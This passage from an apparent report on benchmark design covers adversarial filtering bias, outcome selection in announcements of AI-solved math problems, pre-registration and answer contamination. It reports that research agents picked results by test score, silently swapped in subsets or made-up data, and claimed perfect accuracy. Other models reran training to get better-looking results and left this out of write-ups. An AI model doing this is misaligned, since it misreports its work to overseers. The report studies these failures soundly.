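Tests that people write to defeat a model showed similar signs. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the parts of one such dataset written against it, while most other models scored at chance. This comparison had only two filter models, so it is weak evidence by itself. All of these experiments are good evidence that filtering tasks with one model can penalize related models more than others. But the models they used were small by present standards, and each was trained for a single task, so the size of the penalty may be quite different for today's agents.

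Bowman and Dahl's main objection is that filtering can reduce coverage by removing skills that a task needs but that the filter model has already mastered. This objection would apply even if the filter treated every model alike. If the filter model always balances chemical equations correctly, the finished benchmark will contain no equations to balance, and a later system that is bad at it will lose no points. The score then measures performance only on tasks that one model failed on one occasion, which is not the population anyone wants to measure. Bowman and Dahl would rather researchers built difficult, carefully labelled tests directly and used occasional adversarial rounds as a supplement.

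### The filters in two scientific benchmarks

FrontierScience, which OpenAI released in December 2025, contains the clearest admission of this bias. Forty-two former olympiad medallists and national coaches wrote its olympiad questions, and 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote its research tasks. Each research task was meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours. Each olympiad question then received one independent review from another expert, and each research task received at least two. The 60 published research tasks are split equally among physics, chemistry and biology.

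The writers' questions also had to be difficult for OpenAI's internal models. If a model answered an olympiad question correctly, the question was invalid until its writer changed it. If a model scored highly on the rubric of a research task, the team discarded the task or changed it substantially. Wang and colleagues describe the expected result as "biased against these models relative to others", while OpenAI's announcement uses the milder phrase "somewhat biased". Neither document names the internal models or reports how many attempts each had or how many questions the team dropped, so the size of the bias is unknown.

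The published scores don't show whether the filter put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. If the filter did lower the scores of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2's real lead is larger than one point. But GPT-5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting than the others, and its score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% as that setting increased, a much larger difference than the gap between the two models. A score of 77% also suggests that the filter had only a fairly mild effect on GPT-5.2. The internal models may have been weaker, or rewriting a question may often have made one model fail without making the question hard for the next.

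Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions across more than a hundred academic subjects, used a stricter and better-documented filter. Nearly 1,000 contributors competed for a share of $500,000 in prizes. Before submitting a question, each contributor had to try it on GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Questions without images also had to be tried on o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could answer correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 logged attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that passed the filter. Expert reviewers then reduced these to the public set of 2,500 and a private held-out set.

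This process changed questions as well as filtering them. Contributors could see how the models answered, and the organisers encouraged them to alter a question, for example by adding answer choices, if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. With prizes at stake, many contributors were in effect searching for the weaknesses of six models, four of them from OpenAI.

Phan and colleagues later tested some of the filter models again, along with models that had taken no part. These are the scores on the questions without images, which all eight models could attempt:

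| Filter models | Score | Other models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | Grok 2 | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% |
| o1 | 7.8% | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% |

The filter models scored higher than their screening results suggested, largely because of regression to the mean. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers. They kept questions that the models sometimes answer correctly by chance rather than filter more strictly, and they warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

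The table gives only weak evidence about whether the filter was fair. The models not used in the filter did better on average, but most of them were newer, and one of them, Grok 2, scored lower than three of the filter models. OpenAI's o3-mini, which has the same developer as most of the filter models, came first by a wide margin. Without scores on the questions that the filter rejected, nobody can tell how much of the difference between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 comes from the filter.

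Mathematicians still screen problems this way. The 607 problems in *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) had to be ones that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-5.2 Thinking could solve. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the problem writers tried all ten problems beforehand on several public models, none of which solved any.

### How large the handicap is

The most detailed recent measurements are from Li, who reused stored results from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Li drew random panels of filter models and applied softer rules than the one in Humanity's Last Exam, dropping a task only if about half of the panel or more solved it. A panel member's vote matters only when the other votes leave the task on the threshold, and it then keeps tasks that the member failed and removes tasks that it solved. Taking part can therefore never raise a model's score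 if the same answers are used for filtering and scoring.

With a panel of eight filter models, a member scored 4.07 points lower on BigCodeBench and 6.48 points lower on MMLU than when a model from outside the panel replaced it. Larger panels reduced the loss to 0.39 points on BigCodeBench (96 models) and 1.03 points on MMLU (64 models).

Much of this loss came from using the same answers to select tasks and to score models. When panels voted on one version of the BigCodeBench prompts and Li scored the models on another, members of an eight-model panel lost 1.24 points instead of about 4. The loss was smaller still for models that had never voted but belonged to the same family as a panel member. They scored 0.66 points lower when their family held four of the eight seats than when it held one. That difference could reorder two models that are almost tied, but it is far smaller than the 25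 points in the example of A and B, where a single model decided which tasks to remove.

Li also examined a filter from a published benchmark. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, leaves out MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight were Llama-2 models or their descendants. The five filter models with stored results did 1.68 points worse on the remaining MMLU questions, relative to their scores on all the questions, than similar models that were not used in the filter. The differences ranged from a loss of 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b to a gain of about one point for Yi-6B.

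Pairs of models swapped rank far more often on the surviving questions than on random subsets of the same size. Most of these swaps involved models that scored close to the level of guessing, which may also be why the AFLite rankings were unstable. Among models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, swaps were no more common than expected by chance. Li found 36 reversals that were too large to be due to chance, and in every one the model that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. These reversals are the best evidence that filtering with a model can also handicap its descendants, though people had also reviewed the MMLU-Pro questions after the filter ran, and Li could not separate the effect of the review from that of the filter.

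Not every filter changes model rankings much. BigCodeBench-Hard selects tasks partly by whether fewer than half of a panel solved them, and its ranking of models differed from the full benchmark's about as often as rankings from random subsets would. Many of the models in these studies are several generations old, and none of the measurements covers agents working on scientific tasks.

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) has newer models and a very mild filter. Its builders began with 2,665 questions about Taiwan and dropped the 969 that all seven models in a fixed pool answered correctly. This cannot change the ranking within the pool, because every member loses the same 969 correct answers, but it can help a model outside the pool, such as Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen scored 72.0% on the full set, behind Gemma-4-31B's 73.9%, but both scored 59.0% on the published questions. These scores imply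 that Qwen failed about 50 of the dropped questions, which no longer count against it.

### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to filter against models from several developers, which prevents the worst case, where only one company's models are put at a disadvantage. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) estimates question difficulty with a panel of nine models and allows at most three from any family. Humanity's Last Exam used models from three developers, but most of them came from one developer. If the rule drops any task that any panel model solves, however, each added model is also put at a disadvantage, and a developer with no model on the panel gains. Phang and colleagues also doubted that a mixed panel would reduce the excess of disputed examples, which appeared whichever model they used.

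Authors could instead select questions by human difficulty, for example by keeping those that most specialists outside the exact field get wrong. This method doesn't use any model's answers, so it cannot penalise a model for taking part in the selection. But the resulting test may not be hard for models. GPQA was difficult for human experts, and models still saturated it within two years. Selecting by human difficulty also requires people to sit the test, and Wang and colleagues did not collect human scores for FrontierScience.

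The most direct check is to set aside a random control sample of candidate tasks before filtering and report every system's score on both sets. With 200 control tasks in the example, A and B would each score about 40%, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about four points. A sample of that size could expose a false lead of 25 points but not an effect of one or two points, which OpenTWBench needed its whole collection to detect. The control tasks also need the same expert review as the rest. Humanity's Last Exam sent reviewers only the questions that the models had failed, so a control sample would have meant paying experts to check questions that the benchmark would never use.

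Publishing a filter log takes far fewer resources. Li recommends that the log include the panel's members and their families, the rule and how it treats ties, and each model's result on each candidate. Other researchers could then remove one model's votes, rebuild the task set and see whether the ranking changes. OpenTWBench published its pool and rule, and its builders ran this kind of test for each of the seven models. Outsiders cannot do this for FrontierScience because they don't know which models were used.

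Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter models to measure how hard a filtered test is. A ranking can leave those models out, which solves the problem for them but not for their successors. Leaving out the whole family would be fairer to the successors, but then a benchmark that OpenAI filtered with its own models couldn't be used to evaluate OpenAI's models, which it was partly built to track. Li makes the more practical suggestion of keeping these models in the results but reporting them and their relatives separately from the rest. For a close comparison between developers, separate reporting is most useful alongside a control sample, which can show how much the filter changed each system's score.

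## Choosing problems, or reporting results, after seeing who succeeds

Selection on the outcome means deciding which problems count, or which results to report, after seeing who solved what. An adversarial filter does this by keeping the tasks that a model failed, and a developer can do it by keeping the problems its system solved. This bias is harder to correct than a skewed mix of tasks chosen in advance. If a chemistry benchmark has too many calculations, a reader can give more weight to the mechanism problems it does include, but a reader who sees only a list of successes has no failures to reweight.

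In the example with 1,000 candidate tasks, Systems A and B each solved 400, including 250 that both solved. Removing the tasks A solved left B ahead, 25% to 0%. If A's developer published A's 400 successes as a benchmark, A would score 100% and B would score 62.5%. A system that shares A's solve rate m on the candidate tasks scores m + (1 − m)ρ on such a list, where ρ is again the correlation between the two systems' results. A's 100% would be partly luck. If its successes came from 800 tasks that it solves half the time, it would solve only about half of the list on a second run.

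### What a list of solved problems leaves out

Suppose a company announces that its system has solved ten open problems in mathematics. The system's success rate is 50% if it attempted 20 problems and 1% if it attempted 1,000. The number of solved problems is also a poor way to rank systems, because a system that solves 1% of 1,000 problems solves more than one that solves 5% of 100.

The number of attempts at each problem also matters. A system with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a list of solved problems doesn't distinguish that problem from one the system solves every time. Counting only the cost of successful attempts can also be misleading. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed and each attempt costs $200, the successful attempts cost $2,000, but all the attempts together cost $200,000, or $20,000 per solution.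 A mathematician who picks promising problems or suggests a key step may also have done part of the work.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Building on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, they add that developers often don't disclose the attempts, cost or human guidance involved, and that different models are rarely tested on the same problems.

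In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The announcement, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per problem and noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. OpenAI did describe the human help in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which says that its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, while the system produced the mathematical arguments.

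For a much larger release in October, OpenAI did report how many problems it had attempted. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the release as 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate because a family of results is not the same as a solved problem. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three for a sign error and revised fourteen. Even an exact success rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems.

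### Trying every Erdős problem listed as open

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed many hundreds of problems, some central to their fields and others soon forgotten. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom set up a website to catalogue them, and AI developers have used it as an informal benchmark. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as "open". This label can be misleading, because it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

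Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, avoided choosing among the problems by trying all 700 then listed as open. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes proofs in ordinary prose and uses a language model to check them. The checker passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians reviewed these, set aside 12 as ambiguous, and judged 137 of the other 200 fundamentally flawed.

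The remaining 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them answered a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend. Sometimes the website or Erdős himself had misstated the problem, but more often Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term. The other 13 responses answered the intended question, but the literature already contained solutions to eight of these. Aletheia had identified five of the published solutions itself, and the reviewers found the other three after it had produced its own proofs. The other five solutions seemed new, though some addressed only one part of a problem. The count of new solutions had fallen from nine to five as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts. In later notes, Liu put it at four.

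The same run can therefore produce very different success rates. Of the 200 graded responses, 31.5% were technically correct, but only 6.5% also addressed the intended question. Of all 700 problems, 1.9% received a meaningful answer and 0.7% an apparently new one. All of these figures depend on Aletheia's own checker, because the mathematicians did not grade the other 488 responses, some of which may have been correct.

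Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they settled had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers one of them, and another is a variant of a question from China's 2012 olympiad selection test. Their experts thought none of the five new solutions would merit a research paper by itself. The result is good evidence that an agent can answer neglected questions, but weak evidence about how it would do on questions mathematicians have worked on for years.

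Formal proofs would have saved the reviewers some work. In a discussion of the study on a forum for Lean users (Myers and Asher, 2026), Myers pointed out that formalisation can separate the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 correct ones but helps much less in deciding whether a correct proof is interesting. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, likewise treat correctness, faithfulness to the intended problem and originality as separate questions, each needing its own evidence.

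### Fixing the problems and the budget in advance

*FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 of the 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for difficulty and interest, and included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom then gave every system one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. All the systems used the same harness, without internet access or human guidance. To pass, a system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

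A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four systems, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, which dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest open Erdős problem. Epoch AI had tracked the run's cost using another model's lower prices. At Astra's own prices, the disproof cost $405, which was over the limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

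They separately report their extra attempts with Astra. With larger budgets and varied settings, it solved five of the problems at least once. The cheapest successful attempts, one per problem, cost $1,586 in total, close to the $2,000 that OpenAI gave for its ten problems. But the whole effort cost over $220,000, roughly 140 times as much as those five attempts, because most attempts failed. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

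The benchmark is much better at showing that a capability exists than at ranking systems. If two equally good systems solved two problems between them, one of them would have solved both about half the time. Repeated runs show that Astra's two solutions were not lucky, since it solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four, but the other models had only one attempt at each. A model might also find a valid argument and run out of money while formalising it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page disproof of another Erdős conjecture that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise.

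### A large run that reports all its attempts

In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) give the number of attempts for a far larger set of problems. Their system runs several copies of a model on a proof in parallel, has another copy criticise the results, and keeps shared notes for the next round. They used language models to extract about 3,800 open problems from four collections of papers in combinatorics and theoretical computer science, excluding any that a literature search showed were solved. The system then worked on each problem without human guidance.

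It flagged 485 outputs as promising, and the team estimates, partly from language models' judgements, that about 214 of the problems were solved, or 5.6%. The team applied a stricter standard to the 420 problems from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. There it counted only solutions that it had checked carefully and the source paper's authors had confirmed. Four qualified, though for two of them the authors reviewed only the main idea. The resulting rate was 1%, compared with between 4% and 9% for the other three collections. The STOC problems may have been harder, but the stricter checking probably explains part of the gap.

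| Study | Problems attempted | How the problems were chosen | What counted as a success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 | All those listed as open | Experts judged that it answered the intended question | 13, of which 5 seemed new |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 | One expert's choice | Lean accepted the proof | 2 for the best of five systems |
| Zámečník and colleagues, all papers | 3,800 | Language models extracted them from papers | Mostly the team's estimates | About 214 |
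| Zámečník and colleagues, STOC 2026 only | 420 | The same | The source papers' authors confirmed it | 4 |

The systems can't be ranked by the percentages from these studies. Bolzano's estimated rate is higher than Astra's 3%, but Astra was given problems that an expert had picked for their difficulty, had to write formal proofs and got one attempt at each. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe an earlier run by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in a public Lean library and resolved nine, or 2.5%. However, the statements included variants and separate parts of the same problem, and only four whole problems were unambiguously settled.

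### What pre-registration does and does not fix

Researchers pre-register a study by writing down its plan before they see any results. For a comparison of agents, the plan would name the problems, the systems, the number of attempts, the budget, the human help allowed and the rule for passing. They then report every result. This stops them from dropping failures, repeating an attempt until it works, or relaxing the rule for a result they like. *FrontierMath Erdős* gets most of these benefits by publishing its problems and protocol and keeping its extra attempts out of the scores.

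A fixed list also makes results from outside the study easier to interpret. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from any source by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's October release. Bloom had named the problems in August, so nobody could have selected them based on which ones were solved in October. But the total combines the work of everyone who tried, with different budgets and an unknown number of failures, so 17 out of 68 is not a score for any one system. Developers could also have concentrated on these problems because the list was public.

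Pre-registration doesn't make the listed problems representative. Bloom calls his choice "a very personal and subjective judgement", biased towards topics that he and Erdős liked. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), and he concedes that one new insight might settle all seven, though that would surprise him. Because of such links, the 68 results carry less information than results on 68 unrelated problems would. Epoch AI warns that the benchmark is not a sample of all of mathematics.

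Requiring that a problem still be open also selects on an outcome. By August 2026, AI systems had already solved some Erdős problems, so those could not appear on Bloom's list. Like a mild adversarial filter, this could put the successors of those systems at a disadvantage. The effect on this list is probably small, because Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre. It would be larger for a list of all the remaining open problems, because AI has already solved many of the easier ones.

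Bloom's selection rule reduces the risk that "open" only means neglected. He had previously criticised the use of his site's problems as a benchmark, partly because they vary so much in difficulty and in how hard anyone has tried to solve them. Most of the 68 have received a great deal of attention for decades, although a few may still have surprisingly simple solutions. However, requiring difficult problems meant that four of the five systems scored zero, so the benchmark cannot separate those four. The First Proof project instead uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published, which guarantees that a solution exists. An advantage of open problems is that no published solution can have leaked into a model's training data.

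### When the agent chooses its own benchmarks

Some agents now carry out whole research projects, including choosing the datasets and deciding which results to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that do this for machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four kinds of failure: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and choosing which result to report by its test score, which they call post-hoc selection bias.

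The researchers invented a task so that it could not have been in the underlying models' training data. Each example is a row of symbols with different shapes and colours, and a hidden rule determines whether its correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The agent must develop a method that learns to predict the label. Because they wrote the rules, the researchers could control how difficult each dataset was.

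To test the choice of benchmarks, they offered each system 20 of these datasets and told it to pick four. The datasets had meaningless names and appeared in random order. One version of the prompt gave each dataset's state-of-the-art score, meaning the best result so far, which was higher for easier datasets. The other version left these scores out.

Without the scores in its prompt, The AI Scientist v2 chose benchmarks about evenly across five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% from the easiest level. With the scores, that share rose to 47.1%, and the share from the two hardest levels fell from 41.5% to 24.9%. These figures cover only the research plans that named their benchmarks, which were 308 of 1,000 without the scores and 350 of 1,000 with them. Agent Laboratory showed no such shift. Among its runs that made a selection, it took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of those with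 scores and 79.6% of those without.

The AI Scientist v2 made these choices before running any experiments, so it selected on the results of earlier methods, not its own. An easy dataset would make its accuracy look high, but a strong earlier result would be harder to beat. The experiment shows that the scores influenced the choice, but not that the system was trying to make its own results look good.

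The test of post-hoc selection is more direct. The researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their scores on the training and validation data, which a researcher may properly use to choose a method. In the control version, the test scores followed the same order. In the altered version, the researchers reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices in both versions.

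Both systems chose differently in the altered trials. The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores in 82.0% of control trials and 31.5% of altered trials. It never chose the candidate with the worst scores in control trials, but did so in 49.0% of altered trials. Agent Laboratory chose the best candidate in 78.5% of control trials and 43.5% of altered trials, and its choice of the worst rose from 1.0% to 10.0%.

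Choosing a method by its test score inflates the reported result even when all the methods are equally good. Suppose an agent tries five methods on a test set of 1,000 examples, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 71.7% on average. The best of 50 will score about 73.3%. If a paper reports only that method, readers can't correct for the other 49 the agent tried.

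Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system had trained on test data or deliberately picked the more favorable metric. But both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with made-up data, and did not always disclose it. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on tests where the researchers had flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, after reducing or replacing the dataset each time. These findings come from one artificial task and two systems built on older models such as o3-mini, so newer agents may fail at quite different rates.

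The researchers also tested how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four failures as an auditor. For each failure, it judged 200 projects, half of which contained that failure. The researchers had inserted some of the failures by hand, because data leakage and metric misuse rarely or never occurred naturally. The auditor was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Its detection rate for post-hoc selection rose from 32% to 67%, because the logs contain the experiments that the paper leaves out.

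Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated research. An automated audit would still need human follow-up, because even with the full record the auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects. If ten papers in every hundred were faulty, the auditor would flag about eight of them, along with 27 sound ones.

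## Keeping tasks secret from the systems under test

A comparison will mislead if one system has already seen the answers, even if researchers choose their tasks well and report every result. This contamination can come from the training data or from a web search during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) defines search-time contamination as retrieving a source that contains the test question, or a near-duplicate, alongside its answer, which the agent can copy.

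A model whose training ended before a benchmark came out can't have learned the answers, but it may still find them online. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information that the evaluators didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. The second condition matters in science, where looking things up is part of the job. A chemist working on an unsolved problem can read papers about similar reactions but can't look up the solution.

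Both kinds of contamination can favour one system over another. A model with a later training cutoff (the date when its training data ends) has had more chances to see a published task. Web access helps only the agents that have it and use it well. In CAISI's logs from one public set of computer-security puzzles, GPT-5 and o3 were the only models that passed by finding answers online. A developer may also hold the tasks under a contract, as OpenAI does for much of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it funded.

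### How often agents find answers online

Han and colleagues tested search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset, with its answers, on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI datasets. When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Even a fall of 15 percentage points on 3% of the questions would lower the overall score by less than half a point. The effect could be larger, because Hugging Face may not be the only source of answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* also counts milder leaks, in which an agent finds information about the benchmark or the context of a question but not its answer. Across six public benchmarks, leaks of all kinds raised scores by up to 4%.

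The effect is far larger on problems that models can rarely solve unaided. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, gave seven agents 40 mathematics problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. The agents had up to three hours per problem and had to prove their answers in Lean. When the harness kept prompting them to use all their time, they each solved between zero and seven problems without web access and between two and 27 with it. In 167 of the 181 successes with live web access, the agent had fetched a known solution. On Erdős Problem 152, a typical case, all 28 attempts failed when agents had no web access or could only retrieve pages older than the solution. With the live web, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, each after the agent opened the problem's page or forum thread, which links to a proof.

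Web access also widened the gap between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 4 problems to 3 without it and by 24 to 15 with it. Most of the nine-problem lead therefore reflects skill at finding and adapting published proofs. A mathematician may value that skill, but it does little to predict which model would do better on an unsolved problem.

### Five ways to keep answers out of reach

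The simplest design is a private split, in which authors publish some of their tasks and keep the rest secret, as the builders of FrontierScience did. The published tasks still reveal the topics and style, so a developer can train a model on close imitations. The private questions can leak too, because testing a closed model means sending them to the developer's servers, though the evaluators can keep the answers. Users of the benchmark must trust its authors to guard the answers, and trust developers not to save the questions and work out the answers themselves. Web access can also cause leaks. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* discusses an observation by Anthropic that some commercial websites turn search queries into permanent public pages. An agent's queries can leave partial solutions online for later agents to find.

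A benchmark can also consist almost entirely of unpublished problems. The contributors to First Proof, for example, held back proofs of their own results. FrontierMath's problems are also new, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that they are not public and that models may search the web for papers while attempting them. But the answer to an unpublished problem may already be in the literature. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a preliminary analysis suggests that the model solved one problem using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. This design therefore depends on contributors knowing the literature and on everyone with access to the problems, including any sponsor, keeping them secret.

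A third design uses problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training, or have not appeared at all, so the problems themselves can be public. Epoch AI (2026) notes that nobody had solved any of the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* by June 2026, the latest published training cutoff of any model it had tested. Partial results may still be in the training data, and users must trust the cutoff dates that developers publish.

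Dates alone are not enough if AI systems found the solutions. Yao and colleagues collected 110 recently solved problems, and for 55 of them the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics. OpenAI's models contributed to 46 of those. A later OpenAI model could have inherited something from the system that solved a problem, even if the solution appeared after its cutoff. For each model, Yao and colleagues therefore also report a score that leaves out problems its own family solved and problems with solutions dated on or before its cutoff. These are the results without web access for four of the seven models:

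| Model | Cutoff | Solved, of 40 | Problems left after exclusions | Solved, of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | June 2026 | 7 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 4 | 30 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | June 2026 | 3 | 33 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The exclusions reduce contamination, but they also give each model a different task set. Of the 53 successes that agents achieved without the live web, 44 were on three problems that people had solved and that have short solutions. Those three remain eligible for every model with a June cutoff. If GPT-6.1 Sol, with 15 eligible problems, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 30, had each solved only those three, they would have scored 20% and 10%. Scoring both models only on the problems eligible for both would be fairer, but it would leave at most 15. In the DeepSeek row, a cutoff three months later left only five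 eligible problems, which shows how quickly such a test expires.

Procedural generation avoids this expiry by having a program create new versions of a task. In the LDL cholesterol problem from GeneBench, a new random seed would produce another 520 people with different readings, so a memorised effect of 9.96 mg/dL would be useless. The program would also have to run a sound analysis on each new dataset to obtain the reference answer. The solution method can still leak, because a model trained on a thousand versions could learn to correct for statins and attendance in this problem without learning to notice similar faults elsewhere. Users must also trust whoever wrote the program. Publishing the code lets outsiders inspect it, but it also lets model developers generate as much practice material as they like.

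In the fifth design, an agent must rediscover a published finding without seeing the source. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has 30 main tasks built from papers about the behaviour of language models. In one, the agent must find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long prompt. The agent receives the question, the data and the measures to use, but must design and run its own experiment. In the original paper, accuracy was highest when the information was at the start or the end. A language model breaks the agent's conclusion and the published finding into individual claims and compares them. The strongest agent scored below 50 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of its claims that were correct with the share of the published claims it recovered.

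Even when a source paper is hidden from the agent, its conclusion may be in the model's training data. The source papers appeared at conferences in 2024 and 2025, so an agent using a recent model may be able to recall the conclusion and only need an experiment that appears to support it. Wang, Bai and colleagues compared performance across difficulty levels and cutoff dates and found no strong evidence of systematic contamination, but a comparison with 30 tasks could easily miss a moderate effect.

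### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a rediscovery test for which Epoch AI chose a recent method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model improves by learning from its own earlier mistakes. The first models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could not have read the SDPO paper because they had finished training before it could reach them. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and was asked to invent a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the improvement with SDPO's.

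On a generous reading, Sol's method recovered 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training time. Fable 5 recovered 2%, according to Owen's full report. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better-looking result by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Owen and Bye excluded the gains from those repeats.

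While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI tested two of them, and both did better, though neither fully solved the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, using a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its submission didn't mention SDPO, but Astra had searched the starting code for that name, and Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

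Astra had probably read about the method and Sol had not, so a leaderboard that listed all four models together would make Astra look much more inventive than Sol without establishing that it is. The test also covers only one method. Its results are good evidence that these models struggled to invent and implement something comparable to SDPO, but ranking models by inventiveness would require many such methods, each newer than every model in the comparison.

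### Comparing public and held-out scores

A private set of tasks allows a simple test for leakage. If the tasks are divided at random, the public and private sets should be about equally hard, and a system that has seen neither should score about the same on both. A much higher public score suggests that the system has already seen some of the public tasks.

The test needs many tasks to detect anything small. If a system's true score is p, and the sets contain n₁ and n₂ tasks, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is

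√(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

With 100 tasks in each set and scores near 70%, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(0.0021 + 0.0021), or about 6.5 percentage points. A gap usually needs to be about twice its standard error to stand out from chance, so here it would need to exceed roughly 13 points.

If ten of the 100 public tasks leaked and the system now solves all ten, its public score rises by only about three points, because it would have solved about seven of them anyway. About 43 tasks would have to leak to produce an expected gap of 13 points between the public and held-out scores. Each set would need about 1,800 tasks for a three-point gap to be distinguishable from chance. Enlarging only the held-out set helps much less. With 400 held-out tasks and 100 public ones, the standard error of the gap is still 5.1 points.

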